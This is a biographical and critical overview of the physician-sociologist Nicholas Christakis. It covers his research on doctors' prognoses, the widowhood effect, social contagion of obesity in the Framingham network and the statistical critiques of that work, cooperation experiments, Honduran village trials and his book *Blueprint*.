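# Nicholas Christakis: from hospice medicine to social networks and bots in human groups

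## How did a hospice doctor come to study social networks?

Nicholas A. Christakis (born 1962) is an American physician and sociologist at Yale University, where he directs the Human Nature Lab. He studies how the people around a person affect that person's health and behavior. People outside his field know him mostly for his claim, with the political scientist James Fowler, that conditions such as obesity spread among friends, and more recently for experiments that put simple software agents into human groups. His early work was on dying patients and the doctors who cared for them.

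Christakis earned a BS in biology at Yale in 1984, and an MD and a master's degree in public health at Harvard in 1989. He did his residency in internal medicine at the University of Pennsylvania and stayed on for a doctorate in sociology, which he finished in 1995 under Renée Fox, a sociologist of medicine. Paul Allison, a specialist in statistical methods, sat on his dissertation committee and later co-authored a study of half a million couples with him. Christakis began teaching at the University of Chicago in 1995 and moved his lab to Harvard in 2001. His official biography, the Human Nature Lab's *Nicholas A. Christakis*, lists joint appointments in sociology and medicine at both universities.

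### Why doctors avoid predicting death

His dissertation became his first book, *Death Foretold* (1999), about prognosis, the forecast of how an illness will go. Christakis argued that their profession teaches doctors to avoid making these forecasts, and that religious, moral and nearly magical beliefs influence the ones that even the best-trained American doctors give. One of these beliefs is the self-fulfilling prophecy, the fear that telling a patient death is near will help bring it on.

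This reluctance matters because other medical decisions depend on the forecast. Christakis and Iwashyna (1998), in *Attitude and Self-Reported Practice Regarding Prognostication in a National Sample of Internists*, pointed out that a doctor has to judge a patient "terminally ill" before certain steps can be taken, including withdrawing life support and admitting the patient to hospice care under Medicare, the American public insurance for the elderly. Hospice care aims at comfort instead of cure, and patients qualify if they are expected to live six months or less. A doctor who won't make a prediction, or who wrongly predicts a longer life, therefore keeps the patient from receiving hospice care under Medicare.

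In *Extent and determinants of error in doctors' prognoses in terminally ill patients*, Christakis and Lamont (2000) measured how wrong doctors' predictions of survival are. They followed everyone admitted to five outpatient hospice programmes in Chicago over 130 consecutive days in 1996. As soon as a hospice reported an admission, the researchers telephoned the referring doctor for a four-minute interview and asked how long the patient had to live. They wanted the doctor's own best guess, not what the doctor had told the patient, so kindness to the patient cannot easily explain the answers. They interviewed 365 doctors about 504 patients, and for 468 of those patients they had both a prediction and a date of death.

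Half the patients died within 24 days. Christakis and Lamont counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between 0.67 and 1.33 times as long as predicted. By that standard, 20 per cent of the predictions were accurate, 63 per cent were too optimistic and 17 per cent were too pessimistic. On average, doctors predicted that patients would live 5.3 times as long as they did.

The factor of 5.3 is an average of ratios, and patients who died very soon push it up. A doctor who expects four weeks for a patient who lives four days is wrong by a factor of seven, but only by 24 days. The ratio averaged about 8 for patients who died within a month and about 0.7, an underestimate, for the few who lived past six months. Some of that contrast would appear in any noisy forecast when cases are sorted by outcome. *A Systematic Review of Predictions of Survival in Palliative Care* (2016) gives the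 median prediction as 77 days, a little more than three times the median survival. A commentary in CancerNetwork objected to this way of defining error because patients and families may not regard the difference between two days and four as serious. Christakis and Lamont had also tried a looser definition, which counted a prediction as accurate if the patient lived between half and twice the predicted time. Even then, only 34 per cent of predictions were accurate and 55 per cent were too optimistic.

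So the optimism in this sample is hard to dispute, though its size depends a good deal on the measure. Optimism is also not universal. The same review compared median predicted with median actual survival across 17 studies and found thirteen overestimates and five underestimates, the largest underestimate being 86 days. Predictions are more accurate when the categories are broader. In *The accuracy of clinician predictions of survival*, a 2022 study of 1,833 patients with incurable cancer, doctors and nurses jointly predicted "days", "weeks" or "months or more" and were right 61.9 per cent of the time. But doctors predicted only 37 per cent of the deaths that came within a week.

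Doctors' errors hardly varied with the kind of doctor or patient, though those in the top quarter for years of practice predicted more accurately. Doctors who had known the patient longer did worse. Christakis and Lamont suggested that a personal stake in the outcome clouds judgement, and that a doctor might ask an experienced, less attached colleague for a second opinion. Julia Smith recognised herself in this in a commentary printed with the paper. She had been hopeful about a woman with advanced breast cancer who came in with gastric bleeding, and had not raised the question of resuscitation because she didn't want to frighten her. That night the patient went into shock and was put on a ventilator in intensive care, and her husband was angry that she had been put through it. The idea that attachment clouds judgement fits the paper's figures less well than it seems to. The paper's example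 of the effect of a long relationship is a 12 per cent rise, per year of acquaintance, in the odds of an overly *pessimistic* prediction, and attachment ought to make doctors too optimistic.

Doctors told researchers that patients should ideally have three months of hospice care, but patients typically got one. Christakis and Lamont thought misplaced optimism explained part of the gap. They also cited research in which terminal cancer patients who were too optimistic about their prospects often asked for futile, aggressive treatment.

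### The South Side and the Senate

While at Chicago, Christakis practised as a home hospice physician on the city's South Side, caring for poor, housebound people who were dying. A press profile from February 2000, which is on the Human Nature Lab's site, describes how one of them, "a wonderful old lady", died on a Sunday morning before he could reach her.

In the same year he testified before the Senate Special Committee on Aging about barriers to hospice use, including prognosis. The committee's list of *Hearings* includes one on that subject on 18 September 2000. According to California Healthline's *Hospice Care*, the General Accounting Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, told the hearing that the number of Medicare patients in hospice had risen from 143,110 in 1992 to 358,949 in 1998, while the average length of service had fallen from 74 days to 54. Patients were entering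 hospice later, and inaccurate prognosis was only part of the explanation. William Scanlon (2000) gave the office's view in the title *More Beneficiaries Use Hospice; Many Factors Contribute to Shorter Periods of Use*.

The six-month rule also raised concerns about patients who outlived the limit. In remarks reported in *Researcher unveils new hospice enrollment data*, Christakis said this could happen for only three reasons: fraud, excellent care that prolonged life, or a mistaken prognosis. He complained that the government had never specified how accurate a prognosis had to be. He wanted hospices to stop treating palliative and curative care as mutually exclusive, and doctors to have better training and tools for prediction.

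### From one patient to two people

This early work focused on individual patients and their doctors, and considered spouses only for their bearing on the patient. The Human Nature Lab lists a 1998 paper Christakis wrote with Theodore Iwashyna on the association between a spouse's illness and the dying partner's later use of hospice. Christakis and Iwashyna (2003) then studied outcomes for the spouse. In *The health impact of health care on families*, they examined whether the way one person dies affects how long their spouse lives. They compared widows and widowers whose spouses had used hospice with matched ones whose spouses had not, and found a possible survival benefit for both sexes, though it was statistically significant only among widows. Matching cannot rule out the possibility that couples who chose hospice were already coping better.

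That study grew out of Christakis's interest in the widowhood effect, the rise in a person's risk of death after a spouse dies. Harvard Magazine (2010) put the increase at 30 to 90 per cent over the first three months. Dozens of researchers had documented the effect before Christakis, who wanted to know what caused it. One way to find out is to test whether a spouse's serious illness is enough to raise the risk, even without a death.

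Christakis and Allison (2006), in *Mortality After the Hospitalization of a Spouse*, used Medicare records to follow 518,240 couples aged 65 or over for nine years from January 1993. During those years, 74 per cent of the husbands and 67 per cent of the wives were hospitalized at least once, and 49 per cent of the husbands and 30 per cent of the wives died. The table gives some of their hazard ratios. A ratio of 1.22 means that a partner's risk of dying was 22 per cent higher than that of a comparable person whose spouse was alive and had not been hospitalized. The analysis adjusts for age, poverty and earlier illness, and separates the effect of a spouse's illness from that of any death that followed.

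| What happened to the spouse | Husband's risk of death | Wife's risk of death |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital, colon cancer | 1.02 (not significant) | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Hospital, stroke | 1.06 | 1.05 |
| Hospital, congestive heart failure | 1.12 | 1.15 |
| Hospital, hip or other serious fracture | 1.15 | 1.11 |
| Hospital, psychiatric disease | 1.19 | 1.32 |
| Hospital, dementia | 1.22 | 1.28 |
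| Death | 1.21 | 1.17 |

Across all diagnoses, a wife's hospitalisation raised her husband's risk of death only 22 per cent as much as her death did. For wives, the figure was 16 per cent. The gap was smaller in the first 30 days, when a wife's hospitalisation raised her husband's risk by 35 per cent and her death raised it by 53 per cent. For wives, the figures were 44 and 61 per cent.

The effect of a spouse's illness on a partner's risk of death seems to depend on how much the illness disables the spouse, rather than how likely it is to kill. Only 7.3 per cent of wives who entered hospital with psychiatric disease died within a year, yet their husbands' risk of death rose by 19 per cent. Of wives with pancreatic cancer, 81 per cent died within a year, but Christakis and Allison could detect no added risk to the husbands from the illness itself, though the estimate is imprecise because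 there were only 641 such wives. They read the pattern as a kind of dose–response evidence, in which a heavier burden on the partner brings a larger effect. The risk also followed a U-shape over time, and was lowest between 90 and 180 days after the admission. They suggested that the initial shock wears off, and that the loss of a functioning companion does its harm later.

### What a couple shares

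None of this yet proves that one partner's illness harms the other. Suppose a husband and wife have both smoked for forty years and lived on the same small income beside the same factory. These shared conditions may have caused both her stroke and his death a year later, so her stroke need not have contributed to his death. The couple may also have been alike before they met. Sociologists call the tendency to form ties with similar people homophily, or homogamy in the case of marriage. Researchers can adjust only for recorded factors, such as age and poverty, and Medicare's files do not record smoking.

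Allison and Christakis's answer was to use each couple as its own control. They cut each couple's history into days. For every day they noted whether the husband, say, died on it, and whether the wife had entered hospital in the preceding 30 days (or 60, or up to 720). The model for couple *i* on day *t* has roughly this form:

log odds(wife recently in hospital) = *aᵢ* + *b* × (husband dies on day *t*) + *c* × *t* + *d* × *t*²

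The equation uses the later event to predict the earlier one. A death can only fall on the last day of a couple's record, so a model with death as the outcome breaks down, but an odds ratio is the same in either direction. The term *aᵢ* stands for everything about the couple that stays constant, from schooling to decades of smoking, whether or not anyone measured it. Because the method compares days only within the same couple, that term drops out, and *b* gives the association that remains. An association did remain, with the partner's risk raised for up to two years. Anything that changes for both people at once can still distort the result, such as an infection that both catch in the same week. The researchers acknowledged this, and added that they did not know whether the surviving partners had provided any care or felt any stress.

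Elwert and Christakis (2008), in *Wives and Ex-Wives*, used a neater test for homogamy, the tendency to marry someone like oneself. A man who picks wives who resemble him has presumably done so each time. If that resemblance produced the widowhood effect, his former wife's death should predict his own about as well as his present wife's death does. If the effect comes from losing a companion, his former wife's death should make little difference. In three separate tests, they found strong evidence of an effect for current wives and no statistically significant effect for former ones. They concluded that homogamy does not account for the effect to any substantial degree. This seems right, although a non-significant result does not show that the effect is zero, and couples who divorce may have been less alike to begin with. The test is also less able to rule out hazards in the home a man now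 shares with his present wife, since his former wife has left it.

Later evidence from Japan only partly matches the American findings. In *Mortality After Partner's Cancer Diagnosis or Death*, a 2025 analysis of 55,050 married people, only men's mortality rose significantly after a partner's death. A partner's cancer diagnosis did not raise overall mortality in either sex, which fits the American figures for cancer, but men's suicide rate nearly tripled after a diagnosis.

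### From pairs to networks

By then, Harvard Magazine wrote, Christakis had come to see the widowhood effect as a special case of something more general, like the way spouses influence each other's opinions or give each other colds. Such influence need not be limited to married couples. According to the New Statesman, he had noticed as a young hospice doctor that a death affected more people than the surviving partner. When a daughter nurses her mother, for example, the effects could spread to her husband and then to his friends.

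Following an effect that far requires looking beyond the married couple. A *tie* is a relationship between two people, such as friendship, kinship or working together. A *social network* is a set of people and the ties between them. Christakis uses the term in this sense, which is much older than social networking websites. The smallest network is two people with one tie, such as a married couple. *Social contagion* means that one person's behaviour, feeling or condition causes the same in someone they are tied to. The hospital study does not quite fit this definition, because a wife's dementia harmed her husband without giving him dementia. Christakis and Fowler, who had met through a mutual friend in 2002, took up the separate question of whether the same condition could pass along one tie and then the next. For that they needed to know who people's friends were, which Medicare's files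 did not record.

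## Do habits and health spread from friend to friend?

In 2002, while Christakis was at Harvard, he and Fowler learned that the Framingham Heart Study had paper records showing who its participants' friends were. The study enrolled 5,209 people in Framingham, Massachusetts, in 1948. In 1971 it enrolled a second generation of 5,124, mostly children of the first group and those children's spouses, and it has examined them every few years since. To keep track of them, staff filled in a sheet by hand at each examination, listing the participant's parents, spouse, siblings and children. They also asked for a close friend who would know where the participant was if the study couldn't find them. Only ten of the 5,124 dropped out.

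Nobody had used the sheets for research before Christakis and Fowler entered the names into a computer (*Social Contagion Theory*, 2011). Many of the friends and relatives on the sheets were participants too, so a name often linked two people whose weight nurses had measured for decades. The network had 12,067 people and covered 1971 to 2003. It contained many relatives but few friends. Only 45 per cent of the second generation ever had a friend in the network, and the average was 0.7 friendships per person.

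### The obesity study

Christakis and Fowler (2007), in *The Spread of Obesity in a Large Social Network over 32 Years*, used this network to ask whether one person's weight gain makes a friend's more likely. They counted people as obese if their body-mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) was 30 or more. Their model has roughly this form:

log odds(person obese now) = *a* + *b₁* × (friend obese now) + *b₂* × (friend obese at last examination) + *b₃* × (person obese at last examination) + terms for age, sex, education and examination

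The coefficient of interest is *b₁*, which measures how a friend's present obesity relates to the person's own, given the earlier weight of both. The term *b₂* is meant to account for homophily, the possibility that obese people prefer each other's company, and *b₃* allows for a person's lasting tendency to be heavy.

| Who became obese | Rise in the person's own risk | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
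| A friend, where each had named the other | 171% | 59% to 326% |
| A friend the person had named, who had not named them back | 57% | 6% to 123% |
| Someone who had named the person, but whom the person had not named | Not significant | |
| A brother or sister | 40% | 21% to 60% |
| A husband or wife | 37% | 7% to 73% |
| An immediate neighbour | No effect found | |

These are relative increases, so a 57 per cent rise would take a risk of 10 per cent to about 16 per cent.

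Christakis and Fowler based their argument that one friend's weight gain can cause another's on who had named whom as a friend. If a new fast-food restaurant nearby made two friends gain weight, it should affect them equally, whichever of them had written the other's name on a tracking sheet. But people's weight seemed to follow that of the friends they had named, not that of the people who had named them. Christakis and Fowler thought this was because we respect the people we call friends and may want to be like them.

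Friends who lived hundreds of miles apart resembled each other as much as those who lived close by, which also counts against a local cause. Christakis and Fowler suspected that friends pass on a sense of what weight is acceptable, more than particular habits, because copying a habit ought to require seeing the friend often. In Edge's *Social Networks Are Like the Eye*, Christakis emphasized habits more, saying that a behaviour spreads from one person to another and changes their size. The Framingham records could not show which explanation was right.

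### Three degrees of influence

Christakis and Fowler also looked beyond direct ties. They compared the real network with versions that had the same ties but with obesity randomly reassigned among the members. In the real network, someone with a direct tie to an obese person was about 45 per cent more likely to be obese than in the randomized versions. The excess was about 20 per cent at two steps and 10 per cent at three, and there was none at four.

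In their 2008 papers on smoking and happiness, Christakis and Fowler found clusters that extended as far through the network as those for obesity. As with obesity, the association in smoking didn't depend on how far apart people lived. Friends' and siblings' happiness was associated only if they lived within a few miles of each other. There was also an association between next-door neighbours, but not between people who merely lived on the same block. Christakis and Fowler suggested that emotions need face-to-face contact to spread. Using the same methods, they found no sign that cancer screening or sexual orientation spreads.

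*Connected* (2009), their book for general readers, called this pattern the "three degrees of influence rule". According to this rule, what we do affects our friends, our friends' friends and our friends' friends' friends, and then the effect fades. If so, each person influences dozens or even hundreds of others, including some they have never met. Christakis and Fowler suggested that influence may stop there because it weakens at each step and because a chain of three ties breaks if any one of them is lost.

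The name "three degrees of influence" overstates the evidence, because shuffling traits across a network shows how far resemblance extends, not what caused it. Christakis and Fowler later accepted this and called the phrase "evocative, not definitive". By then they had found clusters that extended to two degrees of separation for divorce and four for sleep and drug use. They wrote that what interested them was that the number of degrees was greater than one.

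### How friends can gain weight together without influence

Homophily and a shared environment can both make friends alike. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017) gives the example of Pat and Lee, two college students who become friends because both have recently had an injury. Their injuries also change their weights, though neither student affects the other.

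An invented example shows how misleading this can be. There are 100 injured students and 100 uninjured ones, none of them obese, and each has one friend from their own group. Over the next few years, 40 of the injured students and 10 of the uninjured become obese, without anyone influencing anyone else. Fifty students now have a friend who became obese. Forty of them are injured and have a 40 per cent risk themselves, and ten are uninjured and have a 10 per cent risk, so we should expect 17 of the 50 to become obese, or 34 per cent. Among the other 150 students, the same calculation gives 33, or 22 per cent.

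So a student whose friend became obese is 55 per cent more likely to become obese too. The numbers are made up, so the match with Framingham's 57 per cent means nothing, but an effect of that size can arise without influence. Controlling for earlier weight doesn't help, since everyone started out the same. The effect would disappear if a researcher compared injured students only with each other, but a researcher who didn't know about the injuries would probably report contagion.

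### The critics and the replies

Cohen-Cole and Fletcher (2008), in *Detecting implausible social network effects in acne, height, and headaches*, tested the method on conditions that friends are unlikely to catch from each other. They analysed between 4,300 and 5,400 participants in Add Health, a survey that followed American adolescents and recorded their friendships. Having a friend with acne was associated with 62 per cent higher odds of acne, and having a friend with headaches with 47 per cent higher odds of headaches. Each extra centimetre of a friend's height was associated with about a fifth of a centimetre in the person's own height. When they adjusted for the adolescents' surroundings, all three associations shrank and were no longer statistically significant.

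Christakis and Fowler replied, correctly, that the acne and headache results had missed the usual 5 per cent threshold even before the adjustment. They also argued that all three conditions might spread a little, because the adolescents reported their own acne and height, and friends may share remedies, or habits of eating and smoking that affect growth. This is a weak answer for height. The estimate was precise, and if the method's defenders have to allow that tall friends make people taller, the method offers little protection against false positives.

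The same critics had also used Add Health to challenge the obesity finding itself. Fowler and Christakis (2008), in *Estimating peer effects on health in social networks*, answered that three of the critics' five analyses had reproduced it. The other two had only failed to reach significance, which is not evidence that there is no effect. In their own analysis of the data, each extra point of body-mass index in a named friend was associated with an extra 0.033 points in the person who had named them. An extra point in the person who did the naming was associated with 0.002 points in the named friend.

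Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, made a more general objection. Suppose Joey jumps off a bridge and his friend Ian jumps too. Ian may be copying Joey. Or the two may have become friends through a love of roller coasters, which comes from a taste for thrills that also makes them jump off bridges. If nobody recorded the taste for thrills, the two cases are hard to tell apart:

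- Joey's past behaviour is a clue to Joey's taste for thrills.
- Because they are friends, Joey's taste for thrills is a clue to Ian's.
- Ian's taste for thrills predicts what Ian will do next.

Joey's behaviour therefore predicts Ian's whether or not Joey has any influence. Shalizi and Thomas proved that, without strong further assumptions, researchers cannot use observational data to separate influence from the tendency of similar people to become friends, even if they control for past behaviour and every recorded trait. Researchers can separate them by measuring either the traits that drive the behaviour or the traits that drive the friendship. Shalizi and Thomas also mentioned Christakis's earlier comparison of wives and ex-wives as an interesting approach.

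They showed that the test based on who named whom can also fail. They simulated a network with homophily but no influence, and one-way friendships still gave unequal associations in the two directions. This can happen if people who are named as friends differ in the hidden trait from those who name them, and if the relationship between the trait and the outcome changes with the level of the trait.

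Christakis and Fowler conceded the logic and acknowledged that their model assumes no homophily on unrecorded traits that also affect the outcome. They said the plausibility of this assumption depends on "the eye of the beholder", but doubted that real networks often meet the conditions under which their test fails. They cited simulations by Iwashyna and colleagues in which people chose friends by a hidden trait and the regression still detected influence reliably, though it was bad at detecting homophily.

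They also cited Tyler VanderWeele, who had calculated how strong hidden factors would have to be to explain the results away. He judged the obesity and smoking results "reasonably robust", happiness and loneliness somewhat less so, and height, acne and headaches easy to explain away. His analysis is their best answer to either critique because it shows how strong hidden factors would have to be, not just that they could explain the results. Readers must still judge how strong those factors are likely to be.

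Lyons (2010), in *The Spread of Evidence-Poor Medicine via Flawed Social-Network Analysis*, attacked the statistics. The estimate for people who had named the participant was a non-significant 13 per cent, with an interval that Lyons put at roughly −28 to 68 per cent, while the estimate for friends the participant had named was 57 per cent, with an interval of 6 to 123. Each estimate lies inside the other's interval, so the study had not shown that the two differ. Christakis and Fowler had treated a result that might be zero as if it were zero, the mistake they accused Cohen-Cole and Fletcher of making. Their Add Health figures have the same problem, since the gap between 0.033 and 0.002 is only about one and a half standard errors if the two estimates are independent.

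Lyons then argued that a real difference would not prove influence either. The Framingham pattern would appear without any influence if people were placed on a map with similar people close together and each named the nearest person as a friend. If Frank names Linda, nobody is more like him than she is, but if only Linda names Frank, someone else is more like him. Pairs who name each other are usually the closest of all. Resemblance is therefore strongest in mutual friendships, weaker when only Frank names Linda, and weakest when only Linda names Frank.

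He also had two complaints about the model. First, the estimates for *b₁* and *b₂* had opposite signs and nearly cancelled out, so if *b₂* measured homophily, homophily would be making friends less alike. Second, the model has a separate equation for each tie, so a person with two friends, only one of them obese, gets two different predictions of the same risk. In general, the equations can all hold only if friends have no effect.

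Christakis and Fowler agreed that the intervals mostly overlap, but pointed out that the same order of effects appears for many behaviours and in two separate datasets, which is unlikely to happen by chance. This doesn't answer the objection about the map, because Lyons's argument predicts the same order everywhere. They responded to the criticism of their model by saying that Lyons had withdrawn some claims in an erratum and that other statisticians had largely refuted the rest. They had also run versions that compare a friend's earlier change with the person's later one, which avoids much of the problem. These versions typically gave effects of similar size, but with less statistical power.

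Lyons had also complained that other researchers could not get the data. Christakis and Fowler answered that a restricted version, with 9,000 of the 12,000 people, had been available since 2009. They wrote that many, but not all, of their results held up in that version.

### What the experiments found

An experimenter can rule out homophily by deciding who meets whom, for example in a public-goods game, where each player can give money to benefit the group or keep it and still profit from what others give. In *Cooperative Behavior Cascades in Human Social Networks*, Fowler and Christakis (2009) reanalysed games from an earlier experiment with 240 people. They played in groups of four, and each player had 20 units of money. Every unit a player gave away paid 0.4 units to each of the four, so the giver lost 0.6 and the group gained 0.6 overall. Players ended with 20 units each if everyone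 kept their money and 32 if everyone gave it all. After each of six rounds, players saw what the others had given and moved to a new group. They were anonymous and never met the same person twice, so they couldn't return favours.

For each extra unit that a groupmate gave, a player gave 0.19 units more to a new set of strangers in the next round. An extra unit from a groupmate's previous groupmate, whom the player had never met, added 0.07 units. In a second version, where players could pay to punish each other, the effect reached a third degree of separation, where an extra unit added 0.06 units.

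Fowler and Christakis added up the statistically significant effects and calculated that each extra unit a player gave in the first round led other players to give three more in total. In the version without punishment, 1.8 of those units came from the three people the giver had met and 1.2 from nine others. Selfishness spread in the same way, and contributions in the version without punishment still tended to fall as the game went on.

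The third-degree effect is surprisingly large. In the version with punishment, the figure for direct contact was 0.18 units. If each player passes on influence at that rate, only about 0.006 units should be left after three steps, a tenth of the reported effect. This calculation is rough, and some pairs were connected through more than one chain of players, which may explain part of the gap.

Suri and Watts (2011), in *Cooperation and Contagion in Web-Based, Networked Public Goods Experiments*, found that generosity spread less far. They ran 113 games online, each with 24 places in a fixed network, and players spent ten rounds with the same five neighbours. In some games they planted artificial players who always gave everything or always gave nothing. People lowered their contributions in response to their neighbours as readily as they raised them, but generous players affected only their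 direct neighbours. The results may differ from those of the earlier games because these players kept the same partners and could reward or punish them, while players in the earlier games always moved to new partners.

What spreads also depends on whether people can choose their partners. In *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks* (2013), Jordan, Rand and colleagues, including Fowler and Christakis, found that both cooperation and selfishness spread in fairly fixed networks. When players could change their ties more freely, selfishness still spread but cooperation did not.

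Airoldi and Christakis (2024) ran a much larger experiment in the western highlands of Honduras, reported in *Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments*. They mapped the social ties of 24,702 people in 176 isolated villages. Over 22 months, health workers visited selected households and taught them about pregnancy, newborn care and childhood illness, including the use of zinc for diarrhoea. The researchers randomly set the share of households taught in each village, from none to all.

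The researchers also randomly assigned each village a method for choosing which households to teach. In some villages they taught randomly chosen households, and in others they taught a friend of each randomly chosen household. Friends chosen this way tend to have more friends than average, because popular people appear on more lists of friends.

Two years after the first survey, Airoldi and Christakis compared answers on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and practice. The lessons had a clear effect on 33 of these in the households that received them. The researchers also tested for contagion, meaning whether teaching some households changed others that had no lessons. Teaching had a significant effect on direct contacts for 11 of the 44 measures of practice, and on people two or more steps away for 10. The effects got smaller with distance. Most practices did not detectably spread, but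 knowledge spread more easily.

Teaching friends helped a little. For 34 of the 117 measures, it achieved the same result with fewer households, an average reduction of 7.4 percentage points. When the researchers accounted for which households had actually received most of their visits, the advantage extended to 93 measures but shrank to 2.9 points.

Random assignment makes this much better evidence of influence than the Framingham study. But a villager who tells a neighbour about zinc is passing on useful advice, and weight may not spread the same way.

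The experiments support a modest form of the original claim, that people influence those around them and some of this influence reaches at least one person further. They don't support three degrees of influence as a general rule, since only the game with punishment showed an effect at that distance. None of the experiments measured obesity. The closest evidence is a trial that Christakis and Fowler cite, in which researchers randomly assigned people to weight-loss treatment and their untreated spouses also benefited. The trial showed influence at one degree, between people who usually eat together.

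## What has he done at Yale, and what do his later books argue?

Christakis ran the Honduran research from Yale, where he had returned in 2013. The Harvard Crimson (2012) reported that he and his wife, the educator Erika Christakis, would step down as heads of Pforzheimer House, a Harvard residence, and leave the following summer. Yale was starting an Institute for Network Science, which Christakis and the computer scientist Daniel Spielman would direct. Christakis said in Yale Daily News' *Yale launches institute to study networks* (2013) that Yale was "moving much more in the direction I was moving", meaning towards research that joins the natural and social sciences.

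The Human Nature Lab predates Christakis's move to Yale. A 2012 speaker's biography on the conference site Sched lists him as director of a lab of that name at Harvard. The lab's official biography of him describes it as one continuous group going back to his years in Chicago, though the name may be more recent.

Soon after arriving at Yale, Christakis described three projects to the Yale Daily News: research on the evolution and genetics of social networks, field trials in poor countries, and online experiments that change the rules by which people interact. His lab has since added work on "hybrid systems" of people and software agents, and has extended its biological research to gut bacteria. Christakis and his colleagues found that Honduran villagers with social ties to each other share more strains of these bacteria. Microbes might therefore be another way some conditions spread between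 friends, though for obesity this is still a hypothesis.

### Lessons that changed who asked whom

A programme that spreads through people's ties might also change those ties, although studies of contagion usually treat the network as fixed. Christakis and his colleagues tested this in *Educational Intervention Re-Wires Social Interactions in Isolated Village Networks* (Papamichalis, Forastiere and colleagues, 2025), the preprint of a paper that *Nature* published in 2026. They analysed 8,331 people in 110 of the 176 villages from the 2024 contagion trial, the ones where the researchers had chosen households at random, without using lists of friends. In 22 villages nobody had the health lessons, in 22 every household did, and in the other 66 the share of households ranged from 5 to 75 per cent.

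The researchers surveyed the villagers in 2016, before the lessons, and again in 2018. They asked whom people would go to for health advice and who came to them. They also asked about friends and about who would lend or borrow a small sum. The average person had 13 ties at the start, about three of them for health advice.

Across all the villages, the lessons made almost no difference to the average number of health-advice ties, because the number changed in opposite directions in villages where few households had lessons and villages where many did. The table gives the changes relative to villages without lessons, as percentages of the average number of ties in those villages.

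| Group | 5–30% of households taught | 50–100% of households taught |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | −6.4% | +7.2% |
| People who had lessons | −12.9% | +8.0% |
| People who had no lessons | −5.1% (not significant) | +3.8% (not significant) |
| No lessons, but a tie to someone who had them | −54.1% | −19.1% |
| No lessons and no such tie | +9.1% | +30.6% |

Papamichalis and colleagues think that people who had lessons became more self-reliant, or choosier about whom they trusted. These people had hardly anyone new to turn to where few others had lessons, but could find each other more easily where lessons were common. The researchers suggest a critical mass at around 30 per cent of households. No village had a share between 30 and 50 per cent, so the critical mass, if there is one, could lie anywhere in that range.

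Data on individual ties fit this account. In villages without lessons, 64 per cent of health-advice ties lasted from one survey to the next. In villages with few lessons, the reported odds correspond to about 57 per cent for ties from a taught person to an untaught one, 53 per cent for ties in the other direction, and 72 per cent for ties between two taught people. Papamichalis and colleagues got similar results when they left out ties within households. Those ties could have distorted the comparison because the lessons went to whole households, so ties between taught people include many husbands and wives, who would probably have kept naming each other anyway.

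The 54 per cent fall is less convincing. It applies to untaught people who had a tie to a taught person at the start. People with more ties were likelier to have one to a taught person, so this group tended to be well connected and had more ties to lose. People with no ties at all fell into the other group and could only gain. Papamichalis and colleagues accept that this kind of sorting explains the gains in the bottom row, but they treat the losses as a real effect of the lessons. Some of the losses may come from the sorting too. Weighted by size, the two groups' changes average out to the small, non-significant changes for untaught people as a whole.

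The lessons also affected other relationships. In villages with few lessons, people's total number of ties, counting friendship, money and health advice together, fell by 5 per cent. Friendship alone showed no significant overall change. In the preprint, many villagers changed whom they relied on, but the researchers found no statistical evidence that the overall shape of the village networks had changed. Forastiere made a stronger claim in *Public health programs can 'rewire' social networks, Yale study finds* (2026), where she said that "the whole structure of people's relationships" can change.

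### *Blueprint* and the social suite

That stability fits an older interest of Christakis's, which is why human networks look so alike in the first place. He gave his answer in *Blueprint* (2019). He argues that natural selection has given humans a "social suite" of eight capacities, and that people build their societies around these almost everywhere:

- having an individual identity and recognising other people's
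- love for partners and children
- friendship
- social networks
- cooperation
- preference for one's own group
- mild hierarchy, meaning relative equality
- learning from other people and teaching them

The best evidence would come from stranding infants on an island and seeing what society they built with no model to copy, but that would be unethical, so Christakis studied shipwrecks as the nearest substitute. In 1864 two ships were wrecked at different ends of Auckland Island, south of New Zealand, and neither crew knew about the other. The five men of the *Grafton* shared the work and taught each other in the evenings, and all survived for more than a year and a half. Nineteen men from the *Invercauld* got ashore, but they split up and left the weak behind, and only three were alive when a ship found them a year later.

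Christakis takes this as a sign that groups do better when they keep to the suite. The *Grafton*'s crew were also luckier, since they could strip their wreck for tools, canvas and timber, while the *Invercauld*'s crew saved almost nothing.

Communes offer a different kind of test, because their founders often tried to abolish part of the suite. Many Israeli kibbutzim had children sleep in communal houses, away from their parents, but eventually stopped. In online experiments described in Law & Liberty's *The Biological Sociology of the Good Society*, people kept their ties to cooperative players and dropped cheats. Christakis and his colleagues also mapped the social networks of the Hadza, hunter-gatherers in Tanzania, and found that they resembled those of modern societies in several ways. Generous Hadza tended to have ties to other generous people. Christakis adds that elephants and dolphins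 have social arrangements like ours.

Showing that a trait exists everywhere doesn't show that it evolved. The philosopher Daniel Dennett pointed out that people everywhere throw spears with the pointed end first, which doesn't require a genetic explanation. Different societies can arrive at the same solution because they face the same problem. Christakis knew of this alternative, as he cites the anthropologist Clyde Kluckhohn in the book's endnotes, put online by the Dutch publisher Uitgeverij Balans (2019). Kluckhohn had suggested shared environments and shared patterns of interaction as possible causes of cultural universals.

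The shipwrecks can't rule this out. The sailors had grown up in societies with friendship, leaders and cooperation, and took these habits ashore with them. Commune founders and online players also brought such habits with them. Their behaviour shows that the suite is hard to get rid of, as we would also expect if it were learned in childhood.

The genetic evidence has a different weakness. Christakis and his colleagues compared identical and fraternal twins and found that a person's position in a social network is partly heritable. But twin studies explain differences between people, and the social suite is supposed to be what people have in common. Ogbunu and Boykin (2019), in *Is There a Human Blueprint?*, reviewed Christakis's book together with the geneticist Robert Plomin's *Blueprint*, which is about how DNA makes individuals who they are. Sound evidence for Plomin's thesis could do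 little to support Christakis's.

Christakis also compares societies to birds' nests and spiders' webs, which are products of an animal's genes outside its body. He calls such a product an "exophenotype", according to World Literature Today's *Blueprint*. A spider can build its web without lessons, but people learn most of what they know about living together. Christakis allows for this. He thinks genes and culture have shaped each other, and he counts learning as part of the suite. That makes his position more plausible but harder to test, because a species that is good at copying could spread cooperation by copying alone.

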